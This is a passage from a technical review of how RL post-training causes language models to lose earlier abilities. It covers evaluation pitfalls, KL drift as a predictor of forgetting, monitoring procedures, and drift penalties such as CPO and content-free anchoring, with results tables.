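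In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into SFT data made of worked solutions from GSM8K. They varied the type of error, its position and the share of solutions affected, and trained OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data. Accuracy after SFT barely predicted accuracy after RL. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average pass@2 after SFT fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, but GRPO on the correct answers raised it to about 60% every time, within half a point of the result after clean SFT.

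The worst of these checkpoints scored close to zero after SFT and still finished within two points of the clean version. By Aphale and Liu's formula, nearly all of its groups should have given no signal at first. Starting below the 8.3% threshold therefore doesn't rule out recovery. Misra and colleagues trained for 40,000 steps, compared with 400 in the programming runs, so there was far more time to reinforce a few early successes.

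They also tried SFT on just eight three-line examples of addition, all with wrong sums. RL then reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no SFT. The eight examples could teach the model how to lay out an answer but not how to reason. The examples may have helped more than the full set because they left the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, which would fit the evidence on overtraining.

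The study used one small model and drew its RL questions from the same dataset as its test. It shows that RL can replace bad reasoning on a task it trains on, but RL might not restore an ability that SFT had damaged if the RL prompts never exercised it.

### A gain and a loss in the same model

The test can also be at fault. In one case from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) ran RL on mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, updating all of its weights. Verma tested the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and in thinking mode, which lets the model write a long passage of reasoning before it answers.

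| Decoding | Before RL | After RL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10.0% | 26.7% | +16.7 |
| Thinking mode | 45.8% | 22.2% | −23.6 |

Verma first recorded the greedy result as a clear success. The model solved five more problems, but Verma now attributes most of that gain to answers that were easier to extract, not to better reasoning. The loss in thinking mode is better established because the scores are averages over three or four seeds, with 95% margins of error of only about 2.5 points before RL and 3.3 after.

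The trained model scored about the same in both modes, while the starting checkpoint gained almost 36 points from thinking. RL seems to have removed the benefit of thinking, the mode people are meant to use with this model. The greedy test therefore missed a serious regression. The thinking-mode test doesn't seem to penalise trained models in general, because a version trained with LoRA scored 46.7% on it, though after only half as many steps.

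Thinking mode can also distort scores, because a response that reaches the token limit before the answer counts as wrong, whatever the model would have written next. Verma recommends checking how many responses hit the limit before trusting a score. A model that reasons at greater length after RL may hit the limit more often and so appear to have got worse.

### Prompts the starting checkpoint can't use

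A chat template is fixed text around a question that marks the user's turn and where the answer should begin. Instruction-tuned models learn a particular template during training, but a pre-trained model may never have been trained on the one a researcher chooses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two pre-trained Qwen2.5-Math models with the template from DeepSeek R1's training, with Qwen's own mathematics template, and with the question alone. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

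| Model | R1 template | Qwen template | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter model could do a good deal of mathematics, but it appeared incapable when prompted with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pre-training data included questions followed directly by answers, which would make a question without a template the familiar format.

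They then ran RL on the smaller model with each format. With suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40%, a gain of 32 points for the R1 template but only 7 for the bare question. Most of the larger gain came from teaching the model to cope with a format that had suppressed abilities it already had.

A baseline that is too low can also hide a loss. If RL had left the smaller model at 25%, a researcher using the R1 template would have reported a gain of 17 points, even though the model scored 33.1% before RL when given only the question. Conversely, a developer who tests the starting checkpoint in its familiar format and the RL-trained model in an unfamiliar one may mistake the effect of the format for a regression. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models score lower without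 their usual template.

### Noise, unequal attempts and memorised answers

Many claims about RL rest on tests as small as AIME 2024. When Hochlehnert and colleagues changed only the random seed, the same model's scores on small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the computer cluster moved it by up to 8. Even consecutive runs of the same model on one cluster scored 19.3% and 23.0%.

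A model's published score can be far from a repeatable one. OpenRS3, a small model trained with RL, scored 46.7% on AIME 2024 according to its developers, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, and Tu and colleagues measured 30.9% in a separate evaluation. If its developers trained it further and then measured 35% under the stricter conditions, the model would seem to have lost almost 12 points from its published score when it had probably improved.

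Published scores can also be too low. Tu and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter RL-trained model from Nvidia and measured 85.7% on AMC 2023, above the 79.3% its developers had reported, but 39.3% on Minerva, below the reported 48.0%. In some papers, the RL-trained model also gets more attempts per question than its baseline. The extra attempts can raise its score even if the policy is no better, and may hide a fall in single-attempt accuracy.

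Memorised test questions distort the baseline in another way. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the correct final answer to 58.0% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, but to none in AIME 2025, which appeared after the model. If the starting checkpoint has memorised answers, its score overstates its reasoning, and RL could lower that score just by disrupting its recall. RL could also make that recall more reliable, which would hide a real loss of reasoning.

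Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested many RL-trained models and concluded that most of the early ones built on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model had not improved significantly. But they tested statistically only for improvement, so a model that had become worse would count as "no significant improvement", just like one that had stayed the same.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

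To measure a regression, a researcher has to run both the exact checkpoint RL started from and the finished model, rather than copy a score from someone else's paper. Both runs need the same script, hardware, software, questions, decoding mode, token limit, number of attempts and rule for extracting answers.

Identical settings can still favour one model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model, and the choice of template raises the same problem. It is safest to report one comparison with identical settings and another with each model's best settings, chosen using questions outside the test. A loss that appears in both is hard to blame on the test. Tu and colleagues would also report the number of unanswered questions, accuracy on the questions both models attempted, and results on at least one test the models could not have memorised.

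The comparison also has to allow for chance. For small tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs of each model. Averaging over runs gives each problem $i$ an accuracy before and after RL. If $d_i$ is the difference between them, $\bar d$ its average over $n$ problems and $s_d$ its standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Comparing the models problem by problem removes the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty. The significance test should be two-sided, to detect losses as well as gains. If $s_d$ is 25 points and the significance level is the usual 5%, a benchmark with 30 problems has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of about 13 points. With 500 problems, it has the same chance of detecting a change of about 3 points. A report of "no regression" on AIME alone is therefore weak evidence that nothing was lost.

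Even a perfect test of the models before and after RL can't show whether SFT made the decline more likely. To find out, a researcher would have to start identical RL runs from several SFT checkpoints, as Aphale and Liu did, and compare each finished model with the checkpoint it started from.

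## Whether measured drift predicts which abilities are lost

Tests before and after RL can show that a model has regressed, but only after the developer has paid for the run. A warning during training would be more useful. KL divergence from the starting checkpoint is the obvious candidate, because Shenfeld and colleagues reported that KL on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting. To be a reliable warning, KL would have to predict forgetting outside their experiments too, and a given value would have to correspond to roughly the same amount of forgetting across runs.

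### Later tests of the KL law

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their two smallest models. They estimated the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint to each trained model on 100 evaluation examples and compared it with the average percentage-point drop on the other tasks.

| Model and method | IFEval: KL / drop | MMLU: KL / drop | Countdown: KL / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
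| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Across these 18 trained models, the correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation in the drop. The law holds for the comparison it was meant to explain, since GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop for each model and task. It fails between the two kinds of SFT, where the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons.

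A fixed KL threshold would not work as a warning either. One GRPO run reached a KL of 70.6 with no average loss, while a Self-SFT run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0. The GRPO runs alone cannot show whether KL would identify an RL run that is going wrong, because none of them went wrong. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation falls to 0.37. These results limit the law but do not refute it. KL separates RL from SFT well but predicts the size of the loss poorly.

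*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the law some support. It describes models of several sizes that were trained for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, with settings from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL per token grew, but larger models lost less. A developer would therefore have to work out separately for each model size how much loss a given KL value indicates.

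The figures least favourable to the law come from *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a study of how to teach finished models new facts from documents. It compares KL on the training documents with drops in IFEval and MATH scores, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The eight correlations range from −0.55 to +0.54. But each uses only six models, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. None of the eight comes close, so they neither confirm nor refute the law. The training was also a form of SFT rather than RL.

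### Which abilities are most at risk

One KL value per run would not show which abilities got worse, even if it predicted the average loss perfectly. In the same study of document training, a simpler guide was when the model had gained each ability. Those it had gained most recently, during its own instruction tuning and RL, fell most.

The table shows the Qwen2.5 model's scores, in percent, as a pre-trained model, as the finished instruction-tuned model, and after further training on synthetic news articles.

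| Test | Pre-trained | Instruction-tuned | After the news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 |
| IFEval | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 |

Across seven tests, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 for this model, 0.98 for Llama, 0.94 for a smaller Qwen2.5 and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The gain and the loss both depend on the instruction-tuned score, so any error in that score raises the correlation. This probably matters little because the changes were 10 to 25 points.

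It is uncertain whether RL follows the same pattern. The collapse in counting that Kumar and colleagues found in vision-language models could test this, but only with the scores from before instruction tuning. A developer who has such scores can make the comparison with very little effort and use it to help decide which abilities to test most often.

### Equal drift with unequal losses

In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) compared runs that had drifted by almost the same amount. Nie trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K with LoRA and used TruthfulQA and part of MMLU to measure how much of the base model's ability each trained model kept. Nie measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rather than KL. MMD compares the average features of two samples of text and is zero when the underlying distributions match. Here the samples were unfinished responses from the original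 and trained models, and the features were based on the responses' wording.

| Run | Drift (MMD) | GSM8K | Earlier ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.00956 | 51.2% | 100% |
| Aggressive SFT | 0.01093 | 42.0% | 83% |
| On-policy distillation, aggressive SFT model as teacher | 0.01092 | 46.6% | 95% |
| On-policy distillation, mild SFT model as teacher | 0.01470 | 51.2% | 98% |
| RL | 0.01098 | 47.2% | 99% |

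Three runs have nearly equal drift, yet they kept 83%, 95% and 99% of the earlier ability. The run with the most drift kept 98%. Nie explains this by arguing that the text on which training corrects the model matters as well as how far the model moves. Aggressive SFT corrects the model on text from a dataset, while distillation and RL correct it on text the model would write itself.

This is good evidence against the rule that more drift of any kind means more forgetting. It is weaker evidence against the KL law, because features based on wording can miss a change in meaning. "The total is 77" and "the total is 71" would have almost identical features, though a model that switched from one to the other might have a large KL. The study also covers only one very small model. Comparing two samples from the same model would show how much of an MMD of 0.011 is noise.

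### Measures taken inside the network

Two models can write different text while computing it in much the same way. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues therefore studied circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further using a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty.

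To find a circuit, the researchers paired each chemistry question with an altered version, such as one about a different molecule. They then replaced the outputs of some attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with the outputs from the altered question. A search found a set of heads, the circuit, whose replacement was enough to change the answer. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The SFT model's circuit kept 52% of them, and the RL model's kept 68%.

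The RL model also kept more of its earlier abilities, although its KL from the original model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured this KL on prompts from the old tasks, so the result doesn't test the law as Shenfeld and colleagues stated it. In one way, the result is harder to reconcile with using drift to predict forgetting, because drift should matter most on old prompts. But it doesn't conflict with Luo and colleagues' bound, which allows a model to drift far without losing anything.

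The study shows a limit on what output KL can predict in one model, but it has several weaknesses as evidence for circuits. It reports which model had the larger KL but not by how much. The RL model had been through two stages of training since the original model, so a larger KL is unsurprising. The circuits are for chemistry questions, the new task, so their survival doesn't show that the circuits for older abilities survived. RL also learned the new task more slowly.

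Comparing internal representations may be more practical than searching for circuits. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One of its measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares which inputs two models represent as similar. Over 48 fine-tuning runs, ranking the models by CKA had a correlation of 0.96 with ranking them by how much ability they kept. On further datasets, CKA measured after the first epoch already gave a correlation of 0.94, so it could serve as an early warning.

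In the toy task of Shenfeld and colleagues, changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly. They measured how far the activations moved, whereas CKA ignores some kinds of movement, such as a rotation of the whole representation. This may explain why the two studies' results differ. But the CLIP study could not clearly distinguish CKA from simpler measures, including the size of the weight change, and it did not involve RL or a model that writes text.

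### Why the choice of prompts matters

KL on the training prompts can stay the same while KL elsewhere varies enormously. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, Luo and colleagues use the approximation

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. Its values depend on the prompts.

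In a hypothetical model with two weights, the outputs on the new task have a sensitivity of 100 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second. On an old task, the sensitivities are 1 and 50. One run changes the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. Another run makes the same change and also changes the second weight by 0.2. The KL on the new task is 0.50 nats in both runs, but on the old task it is 0.005 nats in the first run and about 1.0 nats in the second.

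Kumar and colleagues describe this gap with a transfer coefficient, the largest ratio between the sensitivities on two sets of prompts, taken over the directions in which training moves the weights. Here it is 50/0.01, or 5,000, so a KL of 0.5 on the new task guarantees only that the KL on the old task is below 2,500. If the new task's outputs did not depend on the second weight at all, there would be no upper limit on the old task's KL. Within about 120 steps of their runs, the weights had also left the region where the approximation was reliable.

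Measuring KL on old prompts avoids this problem when the developer has those prompts. Luo and colleagues saved the policy at the end of each task. Later, they had it answer questions from that task and compared the probabilities that it and the current model assigned to the tokens in its answers. They could do this because their sequence had only five tasks. A developer who starts from someone else's model often has none of its training data, and privacy rules may prevent even the original developer from keeping the data.

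Measuring drift on general prompts can partly substitute for measuring it on each task's own inputs, but it can mislead. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tested a method that stores new information in a memory activated by particular short token sequences. This method moved the model's internal representations by only 6.1% on general text, compared with 30.3% for a version of LoRA. But it raised the average loss per token on previously learned tasks by 0.69, compared with 0.46 for LoRA. Drift on each task's own inputs did track the increase in loss.

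Kumar and colleagues compared models on sequences of random tokens, which require no data, and used the comparisons to limit drift during training rather than to warn of it. Their theory suggests that random tokens can reveal broad collateral change but not interference with abilities close to the training task, where the content of the prompts matters. Random text also bypasses the vision encoder of a vision-language model.

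### A monitoring procedure

Since no single number is enough, a developer has to combine several measurements that fail in different ways.

Before the first RL update, researchers save a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint and a set of its responses. Comparing the trained model with this copy distinguishes abilities lost during RL from those lost earlier, but it can't show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left the model in a state from which RL was likely to fail.

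The template, decoding settings and token limit must then stay fixed, which rules out many apparent regressions caused by the test. But a single fixed setting can hide a real loss, as greedy decoding did in Verma's run, so the final checkpoint needs testing in every mode that people will use.

During training, the developer logs KL on the training prompts and on a held-out set of general prompts. The usual log, which Lambert describes, uses the current policy's own responses and so barely registers answers that have disappeared. The saved responses $y_i$ from the starting checkpoint give KL in the other direction at the cost of scoring $N$ texts:

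$$\widehat{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i) - \log\pi(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

KL can rise without anything being wrong. Lambert shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with no KL penalty, in which KL climbed and then fluctuated over about a million responses while the reward improved. He calls this pattern healthy. A very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. If KL rises on the general prompts but hardly changes on the training prompts, the model is probably drifting in skills that the training data leaves out. Measuring KL on either set of prompts would not reveal a bad reward that harms the model while it is still close to the starting checkpoint.

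The developer also scores each ability separately at regular intervals. *CapTrack* (2026) recommends covering default behaviour and reliability as well as knowledge, and reports that these groups drift in different ways that a flat average hides. Sorting the changes from worst to best, as in a worst-$k$ curve, makes a collapse in a single ability easy to see. Separate scores are the most direct evidence of lost skills, but they cover only the abilities tested and don't identify the cause of a loss. For instance, a fall in "I don't know" answers could come from the data or from the reward.

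Following individual training prompts would reveal a run that is narrowing its own data. Shen and colleagues add up every fall in a prompt's success rate, including falls that the model later makes good:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\; m(q,t_{j-1})-m(q,t_j)\big)\Big] = \text{unrecovered loss} + \text{recovered loss}.$$

If the success rate on a prompt goes from 0.2 to 0.8, then to 0.4 and finally to 0.9, the unrecovered loss is zero but the recovered loss is 0.4. Growth in the total recovered loss suggests that the model keeps losing and relearning the same prompts. If the share of prompts with mixed results shrinks at the same time, the model will have fewer chances to relearn them. This log doesn't measure abilities outside the training set.

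The sum is also very sensitive to noise. With eight responses per check, a prompt whose true solve rate stays at 50% will show a false fall of about 10 points per check on average, which adds up to about 100 points after ten checks. Sampling the same checkpoint twice shows how much of the total is noise.

The last comparison is between the training reward and a score not used in training, such as a stricter checker or human ratings of a small sample. If the reward rises while the independent score on the same prompts falls, the reward is the most likely cause. The comparison fails when both scores share a bias, as they partly did before the GPT-4o update, when user ratings were used as both a reward and a test.

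### How large a loss a test can detect

Every score in this procedure has a sampling error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 3.1 points. The 95% margin of error is then about 6 points either way, so a true loss of 5 points could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

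A paired comparison, question by question, can shrink this error. With one attempt at each question, let $b$ be the share of questions that only the starting checkpoint gets right, and $c$ the share that only the trained model gets right. The loss is $b-c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 55% because the trained model misses 45 questions that the starting checkpoint got right and answers 20 correctly that the checkpoint missed. Then $b$ is 0.09, $c$ is 0.04 and the standard error is 1.6 points. The same 5-point loss is now about three standard errors from zero.

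Pairing helps only if the models tend to succeed on the same questions. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each question, two runs of it would disagree on 48% of the questions, and the standard error would still be 3.1 points.

Testing many abilities also makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and repeating the tests at every checkpoint raises it. A developer can check an alarm by retesting the ability on new questions.

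These standard errors are enough to decide whether one particular trained model has regressed. Another run of the same recipe with a different random seed may lose more or less, so the developer has to repeat the training to find out whether the recipe tends to cause the loss.

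## Whether penalising drift prevents regressions

If drift causes regressions, a run that penalises drift should regress less than an otherwise identical run without the penalty. The obvious penalty to test is the KL term already in GRPO.

### How hard the penalty pulls

GRPO charges each sampled token $u-\ln u-1$, where $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. On the first update after sampling, differentiating the objective gives each token a gradient proportional to

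$$\big[A + \beta(u-1)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

For a token that RL has made more likely, $u$ is below 1, so the penalty can subtract at most $\beta$ from the advantage. At $\beta=0.04$, a correct response's advantage of 1.73 falls to no less than 1.69. The penalty matters more when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, because the advantage is then zero, leaving only the pull towards the reference.

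For a token that has become 100 times less likely, the same $\beta$ adds 3.96, which pushes its probability strongly back up. But this happens only when the policy samples the token, which it now does 100 times less often. Over whole responses, removing a solution that the reference gave 1% of the time adds only $-\ln 0.99\approx0.01$ nats to the divergence, which reduces the reward by 0.0004 at $\beta=0.04$. If the reference were the first argument of the divergence, the penalty would be infinite.

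The trainer computes the drift penalty only on the RL prompts. Luo and colleagues say its main purpose is to prevent over-optimisation of the reward, and note that later methods such as DAPO and GSPO drop it so that the model can learn more. The penalty also takes time to compute, and in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with the penalty took 37% longer per step than GSPO.

Dropping the KL penalty isn't always safe. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO on mathematics failed to converge without any KL constraint.

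### Runs with and without the penalty

Chen and colleagues compared RL with a drift penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and without one ($\beta = 0$). The results were much the same, except when they trained Llama on instruction following. This is good evidence that the penalty isn't why RL caused little forgetting in their experiments. It is weaker evidence on whether a penalty can prevent serious forgetting, because most of their GRPO runs had almost none.

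Yue and colleagues added a penalty with $\beta=0.001$ and found a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128. The arithmetic above explains why such a penalty would fail to protect rare solutions, since losing one barely increases the penalty. It doesn't explain why pass@128 was worse than with no penalty. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty reduced learning and gave no reliable protection at high learning rates.

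The sequence of five visual tasks is a better test because forgetting was substantial there. Luo and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs for two model sizes with $\beta=0.04$. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks. The last column shows the share of the improvement over the starting checkpoint that remained at the end of the sequence.

| Model and penalty | Just after each task | At the end | Loss (points) | Gain kept |
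|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, no KL | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 | 57% |
| 2 billion parameters, KL | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 | 67% |
| 4 billion parameters, no KL | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 | 56% |
| 4 billion parameters, KL | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 | 73% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to reduce forgetting and makes the model learn less, but their figures only partly support this. Both models forgot less with the penalty, and the larger one learned nearly as much. The larger model's accuracy on Navigation started at 20.8% and ended at 32.7% with the penalty, compared with 15.3% without it, so the only strict regression among the five tasks disappeared. The smaller model does fit their conclusion, because it learned so much less with the penalty that it finished slightly worse. These are single runs, and the comparison doesn't cover skills outside the sequence of tasks.

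Kumar and colleagues found the largest collapses in those skills. They tried penalty coefficients of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Each cell below gives three values, for training on Navigation, MedBookVQA and Puzzle in that order. Each value is the relative change on the worst of ten outside benchmarks, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
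|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no weight decay | −15.2% / −67.4% / −26.9% | −27.3% / −14.5% / −50.2% | −18.6% / −21.8% / −28.2% |
| GRPO, weight decay | −40.5% / −31.4% / −24.8% | −1.2% / −25.0% / −25.8% | −15.0% / −8.1% / −28.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | −33.2% / −36.0% / −28.4% | −6.3% / −16.8% / −7.8% | −14.2% / −7.6% / −9.6% |

On average, the worst benchmark fell by 30% in the first row, 22% in the second and 18% in the third. The penalty seems to help somewhat, most clearly in the largest model, but a developer couldn't rely on it to prevent regressions. Each coefficient was chosen only for accuracy on the new task, which favours a weak penalty. A stronger one might have protected more of the model's existing abilities while letting it learn less of the new task.

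Results in other model families are even less consistent. With $\beta=0.001$, the worst fall after training on MedBookVQA shrank from 56.6% to 25.6% in InternVL3.5-1B but grew from 13.4% to 52.7% in Gemma 4 E2B. The penalty can subtract at most 0.001 from an advantage, so it is unlikely to have caused the larger fall in Gemma. Each figure again comes from one run.

These results do not rule out drift as a cause of regressions. The penalty limits drift on the RL prompts, while the old-task KL bound concerns drift on prompts from the old tasks. If the two are only loosely connected, we would expect the penalty to protect the old tasks partially and erratically.

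### Holding the important weights still

Luo and colleagues wanted to limit drift on old tasks without keeping the old data. They start from the Fisher approximation to KL and ignore interactions between weights, which leaves

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\sum_k F_{kk}\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the weights at the end of the previous task and $F_{kk}$ is the sensitivity of the old task's outputs to weight $k$. Measuring $F_{kk}$ would take old prompts and extra gradient computations. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), instead looks at how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. Under simplifying assumptions,

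$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{movement of weight }k)^2\big] = \eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_k\,F_{kk}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_A^2$ is the average squared advantage, and $C_k$ depends partly on how consistently the reward pushes that weight in one direction. If $C_k$ is similar for all weights, those that moved most are also the most sensitive.

After each task, CPO adds the most-moved weights in every parameter matrix to a protected set $S$. It takes the top 2.5%, or 10% for the smallest model. Later tasks then carry an extra loss of

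$$\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|, \qquad \lambda=100.$$

CPO uses GSPO for its RL, so GSPO alone is the natural comparison. Each cell gives two average accuracies, the first measured just after each task and the second at the end of training.

| Model | GSPO | GSPO with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 64.7% / 49.9% | 65.3% / 53.8% |
| 4 billion parameters | 70.1% / 55.9% | 69.7% / 67.3% |
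| 8 billion parameters | 69.4% / 55.6% | 69.2% / 67.5% |

With CPO, the two larger models lost only about 2 points instead of 14, and they learned the new tasks just as well. Luo and colleagues also measured much lower KL on the old tasks' prompts. This is some of the best evidence that drift matters, because CPO reduced both drift on old tasks and forgetting without reducing learning.

Both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty mattered. Protecting an equally large random set of weights left the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy at 56.2%, about the same as no protection. Protecting the right weights but penalising squared instead of absolute distances gave only 57.4%. Moving 100 weights by 0.01 each gives a total absolute distance of 1 but a total squared distance of 0.01, so a squared penalty does little to prevent many small changes, which Luo and colleagues think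 add up. They may be right, but their derivation leads to a sum of squares, so the derivation can't fully explain why CPO works.

CPO also protected skills outside the sequence, though unevenly. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on benchmarks of those skills rose from 59.5 to 64.3, but its score on questions about everyday scenes fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

The protected set is empty during the first task, so CPO as designed does nothing in the common case of a single RL run. Kumar and colleagues adapted it by dividing one run into three segments and penalising weight movement between them. The worst benchmark then fell by 23.0% for the smallest model on Navigation, less than with plain GSPO, but by 64.7% for the largest on MedBookVQA. Although this isn't a fair test of CPO's intended use, it does show a limit, because movement within one run identifies the weights that the new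 task uses but doesn't directly identify the ones that older skills need.

An older method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates each weight's sensitivity directly and then freezes the estimate. Adding it to GSPO nearly matched the best result in one run, but in another the score on reading documents fell from 64.4% to 3.8%. The paper attributes the drop to the frozen estimate, which soon goes out of date as the weights change.

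### Comparing the models on random text

Content-free anchoring (CFA), the method Kumar and colleagues propose, restrains outputs instead of weights. Before RL, the frozen starting checkpoint reads 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, and the trainer stores a summary of its next-token predictions at every position. During RL, the policy reads a few of these sequences at each step and pays for predicting something different:

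$$\lambda\cdot\underset{c}{\text{average}}\;\, w(c)\,\Big\|\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v\mid c)-\pi_0(v\mid c)\big)\,\phi(v)\Big\|^2.$$

The average is over every position in the sequences just read, and the sum is over the possible next tokens $v$. Here $c$ is the random text before a given position, and $\phi(v)$ is the model's own embedding of $v$, scaled by a constant. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

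If the policy shifts 0.3 of its probability from "sofa" to another token, the loss at that position is 0.09 times the squared distance between the two tokens' embeddings. A shift to "couch" therefore produces a much smaller loss than a shift to "Tuesday". The KL penalty would be the same for both shifts if "couch" and "Tuesday" had started with equal probability.

The weight $w$ is the rescaled variance of the reference's log-probabilities. It is zero where the reference assigns all probability to one token or equal probability to every token. The penalty therefore concentrates on positions where the reference favours a few candidates.

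Random text can be used to compare the two models because the behaviour that needs protecting is in the reference model's predictions, not in the text itself. But changes to weights that other skills depend on must also alter the model's predictions on that text.

In the earlier example with two weights, KL on the new task missed drift on the old task, which had sensitivities of 1 and 50. If random text has a sensitivity of 10 to each weight, the old task is at most five times as sensitive as the random text in any direction. As long as the quadratic approximation holds, keeping drift on the random text below 0.01 nats therefore keeps drift on the old task below 0.05 nats, even if nobody knows what the old task was.

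Across the nine Qwen3-VL runs with CFA, the largest benchmark drop in each run ranged from 0.1% to 9.1%, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as under ordinary RL. The largest drop was 5.1% on InternVL3.5-1B and 3.6% on Gemma 4 E2B. Outside RL, adding CFA to SFT on MedBookVQA cut the largest drop from 78.8% to 9.1% and lowered accuracy on the new task from 95.1% to 92.5%.

One set of Navigation runs with the 2-billion-parameter model nearly shows where a penalty must be applied. The real text in the table is a curated set of image questions covering five kinds of skill.

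| Penalty | Text on which it acts | Navigation accuracy | Worst benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GSPO) | n/a | 78.7% | −27.9% |
| KL (GRPO) | Navigation prompts | 75.7% | −33.2% |
| KL | Real text | 82.9% | −15.3% |
| KL | Random tokens | 84.2% | −14.5% |
| Weighted embedding distance | Real text | 85.7% | −14.1% |
| Weighted embedding distance | Random tokens | 87.0% | −3.5% |

Applying the KL penalty to text other than the training prompts roughly halved the worst loss, whether that text was real or random. Replacing KL with the weighted embedding distance brought another large improvement, but only when the penalty was applied to random tokens.

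The second row differs from the next two in its prompts, its algorithm (GRPO instead of GSPO) and the text it scores (the policy's own responses instead of fixed text). Worst-case figures are also noisy. As Kumar and colleagues increased the number of real anchors from 320 to 2,560, the worst fall was 9%, then 25%, 14% and 13%. The gap between KL on the Navigation prompts and CFA did hold across three seeds, with worst falls averaging 33.2% and 3.8% respectively.

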